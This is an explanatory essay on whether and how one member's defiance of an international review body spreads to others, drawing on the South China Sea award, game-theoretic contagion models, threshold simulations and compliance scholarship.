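# How Non-Compliance Spreads Among Members of an International Oversight Regime

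## Review bodies, their findings and the ways members defy them

An international oversight regime is a set of shared rules together with a body that checks whether members keep them. The members are mostly states, though companies sometimes make similar commitments. Such regimes cover nuclear material, trade, human rights, war crimes and the use of the sea. Their review bodies (courts, committees, inspectorates, panels) can seldom enforce their findings themselves, so a member can often reject a finding it dislikes and carry on as before. Scholars disagree about whether, and how, one such refusal leads other members to defy the body too. The same question applies to advanced AI, where governments and companies have made commitments but, as of December 2026, no known international body can issue binding findings. The evidence therefore comes mainly from older regimes.

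### How a review works

A review starts from a duty, usually a rule in a treaty. The member reports on its own conduct, lets inspectors in, or answers a complaint from another member. The review body uses this material to reach a finding, its published conclusion on whether the member has kept the rule. During follow-up, the member has some time to correct any violation, and the body then checks again. Many regimes have no penalty for members that still don't comply, but some do. In the World Trade Organization, a member that wins a case and sees no change can get permission to raise tariffs against the loser.

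The main designs differ in where the facts come from and in what happens after a refusal.

| | Court with binding judgments | Inspectorate | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states | International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members question one another on human rights |
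| Source of the facts | Evidence and argument from the two sides | The state's own accounts, plus visits, samples and cameras | The state's report, UN documents and submissions from outside groups |
| Result | A judgment that binds both sides | A technical conclusion; the agency's board can declare non-compliance | Recommendations, which the state may accept or merely note |
| After a refusal | The winner can turn to the UN Security Council | The board reports the state to the Security Council | Criticism, and the same questions at the next review |

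In *Compliance with International Agreements*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (1998) sets out the legal scholar Roger Fisher's distinction between first-order compliance, which means following a standing rule, and second-order compliance, which means carrying out a third party's decision about it. Second-order compliance is easier to count because a ruling names particular acts, whereas nobody knows how many occasions for breaking a treaty have arisen. But rulings are a skewed sample, because the governments most willing to make concessions are also the most likely to submit to a court. A high rate of obedience to courts may therefore overstate how well members would obey if every dispute went to one.

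### Five ways of falling short

Some members fail to comply because they lack money, trained staff or control over their own territory, though they may be trying in good faith. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes wanted regimes to manage compliance through negotiation and positive incentives. According to Simmons, their critics replied that this approach has limits, and that an agreement requiring burdensome changes will need some enforcement.

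In a quiet breach, a member deliberately breaks a rule while denying or hiding it, as Iraq did with the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In an open rejection, a member publicly refuses to accept or carry out a finding but stays in the regime.

A reservation comes earlier than either. The member declares in advance that it does not accept a certain rule or procedure, so the others know what it has not agreed to. If the treaty allows the reservation, a member that relies on it does not breach the treaty. Exit is formal withdrawal from the treaty or organisation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A member that has left owes no new duties under the treaty, but it is still responsible for what it did before leaving.

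Real conduct is often harder to classify. Many treaties can be read in several ways, and governments can be vague or slow on purpose. A state that promises to study a finding, and is still studying it ten years later, has neither rejected it nor complied with it.

Other members learn different things from an open rejection than from a quiet breach. They may never discover a quiet breach, and the effort to hide one suggests that the government still expects blame. An open rejection reaches every member at once and comes with reasons that other governments can repeat. It also challenges the review body itself, because a government that denies the judges' authority has given itself grounds for ignoring their next decision. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes a related argument about reputation, that a government that breaks a legal agreement reveals both its attitude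 to that rule and its respect for law in general.

### China and the South China Sea award

China's refusal to accept a 2016 arbitral award is among the clearest cases of open rejection. The Philippines began arbitration against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in January 2013, and China declined to take part. On 12 July 2016, five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. They also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights in its own exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and minerals, and had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen from Scarborough Shoal. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release announcing the award, *The South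 China Sea Arbitration* (2016), describes it as final and binding. Under the convention, a party's absence does not stop a case, and a tribunal settles disputes about its own jurisdiction.

China answered the same day with the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2016), which declared the award "null and void". China argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands and about sea boundaries, and that the Philippines had promised to negotiate. The convention does not cover sovereignty, and in 2006 China had used an option in Article 298 to exclude boundary disputes from compulsory settlement. China was thus relying on something close to a reservation to justify an open rejection. The arbitrators had taken the 2006 declaration into account. They did not rule on sovereignty or boundaries, and they declined to judge a stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved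 military activities, another excluded subject. The remaining disagreement was over how far the exclusions reach, which the convention leaves to the tribunal to decide.

Ten years later, China was still a party to the convention and still refusing to comply with the award. Fourteen governments urged both sides to abide by it in a text published by Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's reply, *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up* (2026), dismissed the award as "a worthless piece of paper" and asked whether its supporters had given up the maritime claims based on their own small islands. Two days later, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 14, 2026* (2026), a spokesperson presented the refusal itself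 as a defence of the international rule of law.

China's conduct at sea has only partly matched its words. In July 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a research project in Washington, judged in *Failing or Incomplete* that China was in line with 2 of the 11 parts of the ruling that called for action, and that its position on one more was unclear. China had let Filipinos fish around the outside of Scarborough Shoal since late 2016, and it had stopped building artificial islands, though AMTI's explanation was that it had run out of space to build them. The concession at the shoal has since proved fragile. China approved a nature reserve there in September 2025, and its coast guard fired water cannon at Philippine vessels that month and again in July 2026, according to a Reuters timeline in The Straits Times, *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea*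 (2026). Yet on 27 October 2026 the Philippine coast guard found 40 to 50 Filipino boats working in the area and reported no Chinese interference, according to a Philippine newspaper article, *Chinese ships seen near PH fuel distribution to fishermen at Scarborough Shoal* (2026).

The Vietnamese scholar Do (2026) argues in *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed* that China could have responded more quietly, keeping its claims to the islands while accepting that rights over water follow from the convention. Do calls this "calibrated compliance" but concedes that a public raised on nationalism would have seen it as weakness.

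Few governments have publicly sided with China. As of January 2025, AMTI's *Arbitration Support Tracker* counted 27 that fully supported the ruling by calling for it to be respected, 17 that had spoken well of it without going that far, and 8 that had publicly rejected it. Eighteen had moved to full support since November 2022, a shift that AMTI links to the war in Ukraine and a more active Philippine policy. Most countries had taken no position, and none of the Philippines' Southeast Asian neighbours had formally endorsed the ruling. The tracker records what governments say about another country's case, and a government that supports China's refusal has not itself refused a finding. The counts are therefore better evidence of how widely China's reasons have spread than of whether defiance has spread.

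### How defiance could pass between members

Contagion means that one member's defiance causes another's. Several members may also defy at once because of a common cause, such as a shared event or grievance, without influencing each other. For example, a recession might push five governments to break the same trade rule in the same year, and a list of dates would look just like contagion. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the later members would have complied if the first had, which nobody can observe directly.

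In *Violating International Law Is Contagious*, the legal scholar Shai Dothan makes the general argument that non-compliance spreads. He argues that democracies have a stronger incentive to comply than autocracies, but that they too break the law in response to violations by others. Kovac, Dothan and Spruk (2026) develop the idea in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, in which non-compliance spreads outward from autocracies while waves of democratisation counteract this. They leave the question of which channels it spreads through for later work.

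Norm contagion works by changing what members think is acceptable or what they expect others to condemn. Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, examined six cases and found that challengers attack a norm by breaking it when the norm has no system of international negotiation around it. *Why norms rarely die* argues instead that norms survive while compliance rises and falls and interpretations shift, and that this is true even of norms scholars have written off, such as the ban on torture.

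In a compliance spiral, each breach makes compliance less worthwhile for the other members, which leads to further breaches. Contagion can occur without a spiral, since one member may copy another's breach without prompting any more.

Defiance could spread in four ways. One is through lowered expectations. Members see a refusal succeed, expect others to refuse too, and no longer think it worthwhile to comply themselves. This matters most where a rule's benefits depend on wide compliance.

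Members may also defy a finding to protect themselves against a rival's gain. If a competitor builds weapons or subsidises its exports in breach of a finding, a member that keeps complying loses ground, regardless of what it expects other members to do. International Law Reporter's *Dothan* (2024) carries the abstract of a later Dothan paper on this pressure. According to the abstract, a state finds it hard to keep complying when its enemies do not, but has reason to comply when its allies respect the law.

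Members can also reuse the first member's reasons. A state with a disputed reef could borrow China's argument about jurisdiction almost word for word, even if it had lost nothing to China and its expectations of other states had not changed. Norm contagion would mostly happen this way, although a government can borrow an argument it does not believe. Fear of such borrowing may also deter governments from defiance. Simmons quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane, who listed concern about precedents among the reasons governments keep their agreements.

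The last way non-compliance spreads is by weakening the review body. After a member successfully refuses to comply, a court may receive fewer cases or an inspectorate less money, and judges may grow cautious about ruling against powerful members. Defiance then becomes less risky for every government, including those that paid no attention to the first dispute. The other members may be slow to repair the damage. In George Downs and David Rocke's model of the former world trade agreement, which Simmons summarises, governments prefer weak enforcement because they suspect that domestic pressure will one day make them break the rules themselves.

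Each of these routes would produce different evidence. If members defy rulings to protect themselves, defiance should spread among rivals. If they borrow each other's reasons, later refusals should repeat the wording of earlier ones. If defiance weakens the review body, members should also defy it in disputes unrelated to the original one. Lowered expectations are harder to detect because they are beliefs held by officials, and a fall in compliance could equally come from something that affected several members at once.

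There are three competing views of how dangerous it is for a member to openly reject a finding. The first is that a single open rejection can unravel a regime, because each defection gives the remaining members less reason to comply. Supporters of this view often put it in terms of game theory. The second is that most rejections stay isolated, because members follow rules largely for their own reasons, which another member's defiance does not remove. The third is that open rejection can be legitimate dissent, meaning a sincere legal or moral objection that the member would apply to itself and others alike, and that such dissent need not damage the regime.

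## The view that one open rejection can unravel a regime

The argument that a single refusal can bring down a regime works even if nearly all governments would prefer everyone to comply. A government with that preference is still at a disadvantage if it follows a burdensome rule that others ignore. Dothan applies this reasoning to international law as a whole, and sociologists and economists have studied when behaviour spreads from one actor to the next and when it stops spreading.

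### Dothan's argument

Dothan compares compliance to a stag hunt, a game about trust. The game goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who may desert the group to chase a hare. Skyrms opens *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) with that story. In the two-person version, the hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who keeps after the stag when the other leaves gets nothing. Each hunter's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the other to do. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

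According to Dothan, treaties usually work like the stag hunt. Governments sign them because they expect to gain, and the gain depends on the other side doing its part. If two countries agree to build a factory that neither can finish alone, each has good reason to do its share as long as it trusts the other. If one suspects the other will stop, it should stop too, because a half-built factory is worthless. Dothan accepts that cheating can bring a quick profit, but thinks a government that looks ahead would expect to lose more from the end of the project and the damage to its reputation.

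The next step in the argument requires a government that breaks the rules whatever the others do. Dothan assigns this role to autocracies, drawing on Tom Ginsburg's book *Democracies and International Law*. An autocrat who loses power may suffer severe personal consequences, and so cares most about staying in office now, while many of the benefits of compliance come later. Even a world of only law-abiding democracies would still face this risk, because some would eventually turn into autocracies. Dothan adds that the rise of populism may lead some governments to break international law out of spite, to please their voters.

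Law-abiding governments then protect themselves. A democracy that deals with a violator does better by breaking its own commitments than by keeping them and getting nothing in return. But this makes it a risk to its other partners, especially under treaties with many members. Those partners then reconsider their own compliance, and non-compliance "will spread like wildfire even among democracies". Eventually, governments that all wanted mutual compliance break the rules with one another.

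In game theory, players can leave a community of cheats and join a better one, or the community can punish cheats and compensate their victims. Dothan thinks states can do neither, because they cannot move away from their neighbours and are not subject to any effective system of punishment.

The essay discusses violations in general and does not treat the rejection of findings separately. If the argument is right, though, an open rejection should set off the process more easily than a quiet breach, since every member hears about it.

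### How many refusals a regime can stand

In a stag hunt with invented numbers, a member earns 4 from a dealing if both sides comply, 0 if it complies and the other side does not, and 3 if it breaks the rule, whatever the other side does. If a share *p* of the other members comply, and a member is equally likely to deal with any of them, complying earns 4*p* on average, which reaches the 3 from breaking the rule only if *p* is at least 75%.

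In a regime of 20 with four defiant members, each remaining member has 15 of its 19 peers still complying, so complying is still the better choice. A fifth refusal reduces that number to 14, and breach becomes the better choice. All 15 remaining members face the same calculation, so they all stop complying, and everyone ends up with 3 instead of 4. If breach yielded only 1, the share of peers needed to sustain compliance would fall to 25%, and the regime could survive 14 refusals.

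| Defiant members among the 19 others | Share of the others complying | Average gain from complying | Best choice if breach earns 3 | Best choice if breach earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.00 | Comply | Comply |
| 1 | 95% | 3.79 | Comply | Comply |
| 4 | 79% | 3.16 | Comply | Comply |
| 5 | 74% | 2.95 | Breach | Comply |
| 14 | 26% | 1.05 | Breach | Comply |
| 15 | 21% | 0.84 | Breach | Breach |

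With these figures, a single refusal does not unravel the regime. It would lead all the other members to refuse only if the payoff from breach were above 3.79, which is almost as high as the payoff from full cooperation. Members would then gain so little from cooperating that the regime would hardly be worth having.

The stronger claim can hold under either of two assumptions. The first is that complying alone does a member great harm. If complying towards a violator lost a member 20, instead of earning it 0, the first refusal would cut the average gain from complying to 2.74, and everyone would do better to defect. Arms control may be like this, because a state that disarms while its rival does not could lose a war. The second is that members treat one refusal as a sign of more to come. A government that expects 90% of the others to comply expects to earn 3.6 by complying. If it sees a refusal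 succeed and now expects only 70% to comply, that figure drops to 2.8 and it will defect, even though only one member has refused.

Recovery can be harder than collapse. When breach earns 3, five refusals destroy compliance, but after the collapse no member gains by returning until 15 others have done so. Dothan relies on this kind of imbalance. If a member loses more by complying when another violates than it gains by complying when the other complies, random changes of government will tip a group into breach more easily than out of it. In the example, the loss is 3 and the gain is 1. But if breach earns only 1, it takes 15 refusals to destroy compliance and only five returning members to restore it. Dothan does not estimate the payoffs of any real treaty, so the essay does not show whether actual regimes collapse more easily than they recover.

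### Members with different limits

The example treats all members as identical. If they differ, one refusal can spread much further. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this using riots. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. People with a threshold of zero riot even if nobody else does, while cautious people wait until most of the crowd has joined and the risk of arrest is low.

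A regime might have ten members with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a member's threshold is the number of refusals it must see before it refuses too. The member with threshold 0 defies the review body on its own. That is enough for the member with threshold 1, those two bring in the member with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all ten have defected. If the threshold of 1 were raised to 2, the first member would still refuse, but the chain would stop there because every other member would be waiting for at least two refusals. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

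Granovetter described the process with one equation, *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The chain stops when the share who have joined equals the share willing to join at that level. Sudden jumps can occur even when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter also considered groups of 100 with thresholds distributed this way around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

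Two regimes that differ only in one government's limit can thus end very differently after the same refusal, so the outcome is a poor guide to what members believe. An observer who saw all ten defect might conclude that nobody had cared about the rules, and one who saw the chain stop might credit the other nine with firm principles.

The stag hunt suggests where the thresholds might come from. In the regime of 20, a member that earns 3 from breach has a threshold of five, and one that earns 1 has a threshold of 15. For a lone refusal to lead all 20 to breach one by one, the members' gains from breach would have to rise in even steps from almost nothing to more than 4. Such even spacing is unlikely to arise by chance. When Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, 51% of them produced no rioters or only one.

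A gap may not protect a regime for long. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before enough others had acted to meet their threshold, hold back after it was met, or drop out again. With small errors like these, averaging about 3% in one version, most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model disappeared. A chance action could carry a chain over a gap or start a chain in a group with no instigator. The effects were stronger in larger groups. In an oversight regime, an election or a coup could produce the missing refusal for reasons unrelated to the original dispute. The outcome would then depend less on one government's exact threshold and more on how much the members as a whole gain from defying the rules.

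### A simulation of the Council of Europe

Luckner and Fikfak, in *Not All Nations at All Times*, built a threshold model of an actual regime. They simulated the 47 states that belonged to the Council of Europe before Russia's expulsion in 2022, all of which had accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. Each simulated state is compliant, non-compliant or in transition between the two. It has a fixed set of "neighbours", which the program picks at random, regardless of geography. If enough neighbours behave differently from the state, it may move one step towards their behaviour, and it is more likely to move when more of them differ.

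Luckner and Fikfak varied the number of neighbours from 2 to 24, the share of neighbours needed for imitation from 50% to 90%, and the share of states complying at the start from 10% to 90%. They ran each version for 100 steps. More than half of the runs ended with fewer than half of the states complying. In most runs, the compliance rate hardly changed after the first few steps. If states imitated others readily, either all or none of them tended to end up complying, while states that imitated less readily usually ended up mixed.

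The drift towards non-compliance may come partly from how the model counts neighbours. Both non-compliant neighbours and those in transition count as a reason for a compliant state to change, but only compliant neighbours count as a reason for a non-compliant state to change. States in transition therefore help to move others towards non-compliance but not towards compliance, even if they are becoming compliant themselves.

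The model's early lock-in does not match the court's history. Luckner and Fikfak point out that Council of Europe members overlooked non-compliance for a period, and that compliance rates later rose greatly. They present the model as a proof of concept and plan to replace its random links with cultural, economic and geographical ones. The states in the model respond to peer pressure rather than to the disadvantages of complying when others do not. Even if the model fit the history better, it would therefore support norm contagion more than Dothan's account of self-protection.

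Real non-compliance with the court looks patchier than the simulation would suggest. CORDIS's *Understanding how countries react to and enforce international court decisions*, a European Commission summary of the project behind the model, reports that almost 10,000 judgments, over half of the total, were unenforced. But the researchers found that the problem was concentrated in a few states and that most failures came from a lack of know-how. Those states could still have influenced one another, but if defiance spread easily through the whole membership, it should not have remained so concentrated.

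### Repeated play and the fear of collapse

Governments deal with one another year after year, so a government that breaches an agreement can lose the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose two governments each gain 1 a year while both comply and nothing once both stop. One of them can cheat and gain 2 this year, but its partner will never cooperate again. Cheating then leaves the government better off only if it values next year less than half as much as this year. If cheating brought in 10, it would benefit any government that valued next year less than 90% as much as this year.

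These figures cast doubt on Dothan's claim that autocracies will violate whatever others do. Only a very impatient ruler would give up a good long-term deal for a small gain, and an autocrat who expects to govern for decades may be more patient than a prime minister facing an election. Autocracies might still defy findings that threaten their survival or a very valuable claim, as might some democracies. The rest of the argument requires only that some government be in that position, whatever its political system.

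In repeated games, contagion can also help sustain cooperation. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that communities whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains the mechanism. Players meet in random pairs, without recognising each other, and play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone begins by cooperating and switches to defection for good after meeting one defector. A player who defects therefore turns its partner into a defector, both then turn their next partners, and eventually nobody is left who will cooperate. If players care enough about the future, this prospect deters them from defecting in the first place.

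The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so the breakdown would take at least five rounds to reach every member of a 20-member community and at least eight in a group the size of the United Nations, which has 193 members. In a larger group, the punishment arrives later and members must be more patient for the arrangement to hold, though the delay grows much more slowly than the group.

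In a regime of this type, compliance would look solid for years because one refusal could destroy it. Although a misunderstanding would set off the same collapse as a deliberate breach, Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that such punishments can survive small amounts of error. Wolitzky describes one of Ellison's solutions, in which everyone starts cooperating again when a random public signal appears. Treaty members could perhaps do something similar by agreeing at a conference to forgive past breaches.

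Members who never cooperate are a bigger problem than members who make mistakes. Wolitzky reports a result with the economist Takuo Sugaya about large groups whose players cannot recognise each other. If each player has even a small fixed chance of being committed to always defecting, cooperation almost disappears once the group is large enough, however patient the others are. Such a group already has many committed defectors, so one more defection changes little, and the threat of starting a collapse no longer deters anyone. This is close to Dothan's picture, in which a few unconditional violators ruin cooperation for the rest.

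The result changes if players can recognise each other and meet often. Each pair can then cooperate until one side cheats, without involving anyone else. Whether this is possible depends on (1 − *δ*)*N*, where *N* is the number of players and *δ* is how much a player values the next round relative to this one. If *δ* is 0.99, the figure is 0.2 for 20 players and 20 for 2,000. Patient players can sustain cooperation when this figure is small, but when it is large they meet any given partner too rarely for a separate threat to work. An oversight regime has at most a couple of hundred governments in constant contact, so it is closer to the case in which cooperation can survive.

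### Answering breach with breach

Dothan is right that no world government punishes treaty violations, but injured states have some power to respond themselves. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties operate, sets out part of that power. A party commits a material breach if it wrongly repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty does this, the other may end or suspend the treaty.

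For treaties with many members, the convention is mostly designed to keep the response between the violator and its victims. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A single party may stop performing towards all the others only if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This exception permits very nearly what Dothan predicts. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the text, had disarmament treaties in mind, since a state cannot easily rearm against a rival that is rearming while still disarming towards its friends.

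Refusing a finding is not always a material breach. A government may lawfully ignore a finding that is only a recommendation. Refusing a binding finding breaks the duty to carry it out, but other members could still disagree about whether that duty is essential to the treaty.

Countermeasures offer a more limited response. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an injured state may temporarily withhold something it owes the violator to make the violator comply. The response must be proportionate to the injury and end when the violator returns to compliance. As a rule, the injured state must also call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate. The World Trade Organization forbids its members to retaliate under its agreements without permission.

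A dispute over dams on the Danube resembles Dothan's factory example. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build locks and dams together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997, in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had no right to abandon the works and that Czechoslovakia's diversion was unlawful because it was out of proportion to the injury. The court also held that the two breaches had not ended the treaty. The case supports Dothan's view that one breach can provoke another, but it also shows that the law does not excuse every provoked breach.

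Human rights treaties largely rule out this kind of exchange. Article 60 does not allow states to suspend provisions that protect people under treaties of a humanitarian character, and countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights. If one government tortures prisoners, its neighbour gains no right to torture its own. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights explained that the European Convention creates "objective obligations" beyond promises between states. A government may still break this rule, but torturing its own prisoners would not protect it from its neighbour, so the motive Dothan's argument relies on is weak here.

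The argument therefore applies best where members cannot withhold compliance from the violator alone. A government can raise tariffs against one country and leave the rest of its trade untouched, but it can't easily target one country when the rule concerns the size of its arsenal or its total emissions.

### Whether states meet at random

Dothan borrows an evolutionary result from a thought experiment in which hunters are paired at random. But governments know who their partners are and have some choice among them. In the regime of 20, suppose five members are defiant and breach earns 3. A member that must treat everyone alike will defect. If it can comply with the 14 compliant partners and breach only towards the five violators, it earns an average of 3.74, against 3 for breaching towards everyone. All the compliers can do the same, in which case the defiance spreads no further.

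Uneven contact can also make the problem worse. A member that has half its dealings with the five violators earns an average of only 2 by complying in all its dealings, and it would defect even if most of the regime complied. A member that has 90% of its dealings with compliers would earn 3.6 and keep complying. Defiance might then spread throughout one region or alliance but not beyond it.

Granovetter's model also accounts for close relationships. In one example, a person will join a riot once half the crowd has, but only 48 of 100 people have joined. If the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend double weight, the share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A refusal by a close ally could push a government over its threshold in the same way. Yet personal ties often stopped Granovetter's longest chains. When he added them to the crowd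 with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter, because the person with the next-lowest threshold often gave more weight to people other than that rioter.

Governments also need to know who has broken the rules, including in disputes that did not involve them. Wolitzky describes a model in which players tell each other about everyone else's standing before they deal. Such gossip can sustain cooperation in large groups where personal experience would not be enough. Review bodies supply similar information when they publish findings. If a member rejects a finding, the others can still use it to decide whom to trust, as long as they still believe what the review body publishes.

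## The view that most rejections stay isolated

Some people think rejections seldom spread far, because few governments base their own compliance on what other members do.

### Causes that do not spread

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They attributed most apparent violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy or a legal system. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the main chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, a problem that does not spread from one country to another.

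Unclear wording is more likely to spread non-compliance, since one government can copy a loophole that another has found. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside the border. If they were right, the lack of a reaction emboldened the same government, and in a treaty with more members it could have emboldened others.

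The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the Soviet Union's breach of it with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States complained about the radar for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which remain useful even when the average driver exceeds them by ten miles an hour.

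They also think that theorists have exaggerated the temptation to stop contributing when others do. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, they point out that a state will keep contributing to a shared benefit if its own share is worth more than its contribution. If cutting pollution costs a country 5 and saves its own people 8 in medical bills, it gains 3 even if its neighbour cuts nothing. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a member that complies alone gets nothing.

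Chayes and Chayes accept that a regime might collapse if defections reached a critical mass, or if a major player committed a flagrant violation. In 1989, the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Any member could legally opt out, but the United States and several European countries pressed Japan, a major importer, not to. Chayes and Chayes think little of the regime would have remained if Japan had kept importing ivory. On their account, some defiance stays isolated because other members act to contain it.

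The three causes Chayes and Chayes give for non-compliance explain failures to keep a rule better than they explain open rejections. Once a review body has interpreted the rule, offered help and allowed time for changes, a government has few excuses left and must either conform or openly flout its obligation, which they call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". China has been in that position for ten years. The argument therefore suggests that open rejections will be rare, but rare rejections can still spread.

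Chayes and Chayes also admit that nobody can test their starting assumption that states generally tend to comply. They ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

### Reasons for complying at home

Many pressures to comply come from inside a country. Officials follow established rules by habit, and reopening every decision would take time they do not have. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test. The unit's rules were secret and convenient for the administration, yet officials applied them conscientiously.

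Governments may also want an outside constraint. As Simmons explains, a free trade agreement can help a government resist a powerful industry, and politicians often find a concession easier to defend at home when a third party has ordered it. Where treaties form part of domestic law, national judges may also enforce them. All these reasons to comply remain when another government refuses.

Domestic politics can also lead states to defy a regime. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) identify pressure from interest groups as the most conspicuous cause of violations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers, the United States limited sugar imports and Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus. Each did so to protect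 its own producers and needed no foreign example.

Changes at home can also end defiance. The Gambia and South Africa both announced that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. According to Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, both reversed their decisions because of domestic political and legal developments.

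Foreign examples can still influence whether a country complies. An opposition party can point to a government that ignored a ruling and suffered nothing, and a finance minister can then no longer credibly warn that refusal would be ruinous. A foreign refusal will matter most where domestic supporters and opponents of compliance are evenly matched.

### What a good compliance record proves

Downs and colleagues call the Chayes position "managerial" and argue that it relies on a biased sample. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75% and is pleased to find that the players make no more mistakes than those in a rival district. She overlooks the possibility that they switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with their treaties because they avoid signing ones that would be hard to comply with.

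One way to measure a treaty's difficulty is by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on an agreement to lower them. A 5% cut survives if cheating ends cooperation for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the model shows why a record of good compliance without punishment might not carry over to stricter rules.

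Several well-known agreements demanded less of governments than they appeared to. The 1979 US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Most of the fall in emissions credited to the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. In world trade and European integration, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they took on more demanding rules.

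Downs and colleagues do not study contagion, but their criticism applies to it as well. If a rule requires almost nothing, one member's refusal gives the others no reason to follow. Isolated refusals under such rules are therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a demanding one. Their account of eleven international fisheries commissions is more worrying, because rich countries could have monitored their fleets but saw little reason to make their fishermen obey limits that other countries would probably ignore. Defiance could spread through such lowered expectations.

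Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978, governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to almost 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Because easier inspection and harsher penalties arrived together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

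The enforcement school has not shown that punishment explains most cooperation either. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more to promote cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

### How rules survive being broken

Another reason to expect rejections to stay isolated is that a government can reject a finding without attacking the rule behind it. In *Things we lost in the fire*, the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about a rule's application from disputes about its validity. Disputes about application concern whether a rule covers a particular situation and what it requires there, while disputes about validity concern whether the rule should govern that kind of situation at all. A government that denies that its interrogators' methods amount to torture disputes the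 application of the ban, whereas one that claims a right to torture in emergencies disputes its validity.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of the norms' core claims. Norms remained robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, as long as the dispute did not become permanent. In the recent cases they studied, challengers moved from disputing application to disputing validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly.

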